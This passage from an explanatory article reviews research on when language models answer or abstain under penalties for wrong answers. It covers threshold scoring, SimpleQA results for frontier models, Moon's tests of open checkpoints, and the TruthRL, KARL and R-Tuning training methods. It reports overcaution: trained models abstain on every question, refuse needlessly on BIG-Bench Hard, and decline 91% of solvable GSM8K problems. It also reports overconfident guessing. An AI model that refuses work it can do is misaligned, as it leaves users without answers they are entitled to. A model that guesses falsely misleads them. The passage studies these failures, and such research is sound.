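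An equivalent version gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This version connects abstention to stated confidence. Suppose a model has confidence q and answers only when q is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

qc + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ + ½[c − (q − c)²]

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part in square brackets is the RLCR reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score. As Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out, proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like this one. A model that obeyed every threshold would therefore reveal its confidence without stating a number. If it were 50% sure, it would answer at every threshold below 0.5 and abstain at every threshold above.

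### Frontier models adjust, but not enough

In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues also tested four frontier models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check for guessing. In the check, the model answers the question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The published scores imply roughly these results when the prompt says nothing about scoring:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | With the check: right | Wrong | Declined |
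|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raised every model's score.

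Stating the penalty also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, explaining the scoring in the prompt raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they remained overconfident. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

### Abstaining without obeying the threshold

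A model that abstains more when a prompt states a threshold may only be reacting to the mention of abstention. In November 2026, Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of mentioning abstention, using four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon tested each family after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in its final form, giving all twelve checkpoints short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

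Some prompts stated only the scoring rule. Others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the checkpoints abstained on average over 500 questions:

| | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, when it should have stayed the same or risen.

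Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the line, some checkpoints declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. A model with fixed beliefs would never do this if it followed the rule. These reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for the worst checkpoint. Stating a different threshold could in principle change a model's beliefs about the answer, but that would not be a useful way to respond to a scoring rule.

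With the line, abstention was already so high at 0.5 that it had little room to rise. The models might even have been following instructions, despite the flat rate, if they believed nearly all their answers were probably wrong. That belief would have been too pessimistic, because after a simple correction to the models' own estimates, 46% of the questions were worth answering at a threshold of 0.5. Lack of room also doesn't explain the results for four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Their rates rose by at most 3.4 points between the same thresholds.

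Moon then told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right and let them choose between giving it and abstaining. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but when it answered questions itself, its abstention still barely changed with the threshold, so being able to compare two numbers was evidently not enough to make it follow the threshold.

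Preference training doesn't seem to be the main cause. It made all four model families more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9 points on average, but their scores under the threshold rule improved. At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve checkpoints still did worse than a model that never answers.

Large models can get better at saying "I don't know" when the prompt breaks the task into steps. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and then give the answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. In a separate test on Gemma 3 27B, adding a pattern of activations associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This is good evidence that abstention depends partly on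 internal confidence.

Even so, Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in that study when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four choices, so coherent confidence in the best option should have been at least 25%, and GPT-4o should have answered every question.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Developers can also build the cost of error into the training reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages when the models had no search results to consult:

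| Training | Llama: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| Right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The three-level reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and Qwen's by almost four fifths. Nearly all the extra abstentions replaced answers that the original models got wrong. But accuracy was about 6 points lower for Llama and 10 points lower for Qwen than with training on right answers only.

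In this experiment, RLHF left Qwen's abstention rate unchanged and raised Llama's, though different preference data could have a different effect. Rewarding only right answers almost eliminated abstention in both models, causing the decline usually attributed to raters.

The reward for abstaining sets an implicit threshold. If abstaining earns r, guessing earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model should abstain when p is below (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG, this time with search results:

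| Reward for abstaining | Should abstain below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that the highest reward encourages too much abstention, but that depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6. If a right answer earns 1 point, this change lowers the total score when a wrong answer loses 1 point and raises it when a wrong answer loses 3.

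The three-level reward also helped with questions that offered two candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", where a guess has an even chance of being right. Llama's wrong answers to these comparison questions fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, but abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the improvement came from more right answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether Llama learned to abstain when the two options were evenly balanced.

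### When abstention takes over

Rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, a model trained with the three-level reward soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. This happened because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same question. Early in training, many groups of responses contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Abstaining always has the highest reward in these groups, so training reinforces it.

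GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. If one response in eight abstains and the rest are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, whether it scored 1 point more than a wrong answer or 0.01 more. Once every response abstains, all the rewards are equal, so the model has nothing to learn from.

KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, changes the reward according to the group. If at least one response is right, abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers still earn −1. Training starts with a stage in which half the questions reward only right answers, so that the model explores what it knows before it learns to abstain. The results on NaturalQuestions were:

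| Training | Llama: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL kept more right answers than the simpler reward did, but also more wrong ones, so whether it is an improvement again depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. For Llama, KARL scores higher if the penalty is less than 1.5 points per wrong answer. For Qwen, it scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.75, so the simpler reward is better at a penalty of 1.

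KARL is also a poor way to teach abstention on evenly balanced questions, because its reward treats a question as answerable if any guess is right. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and seven of its eight responses guess while the eighth abstains. At least one guess will be right in 127 cases out of 128, so the abstention almost always earns −1, while a guess earns 0 on average.

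Gao and colleagues also found that a model may not recover its ability to abstain. When the first stage of training rewarded only correct answers, on every question, Llama stopped abstaining. It did not start again in the second stage because it no longer produced any abstentions for the new reward to reinforce. A developer who wants a model to say "I don't know" should therefore not begin with a long period of rewarding accuracy alone.

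Needless refusals can spread to tasks outside the training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the three-level reward raised Llama's abstention rate from 2.1% to 28.1% and lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, accuracy was 62.5%.

Supervised fine-tuning can do more harm. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to training questions it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the R-Tuned model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, although the original model had solved 83%. A model trained with the three-level reward instead abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

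### One model for every threshold

Each of these rewards trains a model for a single level of risk, but the same chatbot may help with both homework and medication. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes a three-level reward with an adjustable penalty λ, and suggests setting λ to 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A model should then abstain when its confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for homework and about 99% for diagnosis. Training a separate model for each penalty would be expensive, so researchers have tried to train one model that follows the threshold stated in the prompt.

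Training models to say "I don't know" when they should has proved difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model with a random confidence threshold between 0 and 1 in each prompt and a matching penalty. In preliminary experiments, the model made fewer errors overall, but it refused to answer about equally often whatever the threshold was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes another method, RLEC, for training models to adapt their decisions to such thresholds.

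Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples of correct decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

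A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the probability it gave to "yes" into a calibrated estimate, and showed the answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. With this method, a higher threshold never produces more answers, and at a threshold of 0.5 the method clearly outscored the models' own decisions about whether to answer. However, the conversion needs questions that have known answers and resemble the ones users ask. When Moon calibrated the estimates on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had answered none.
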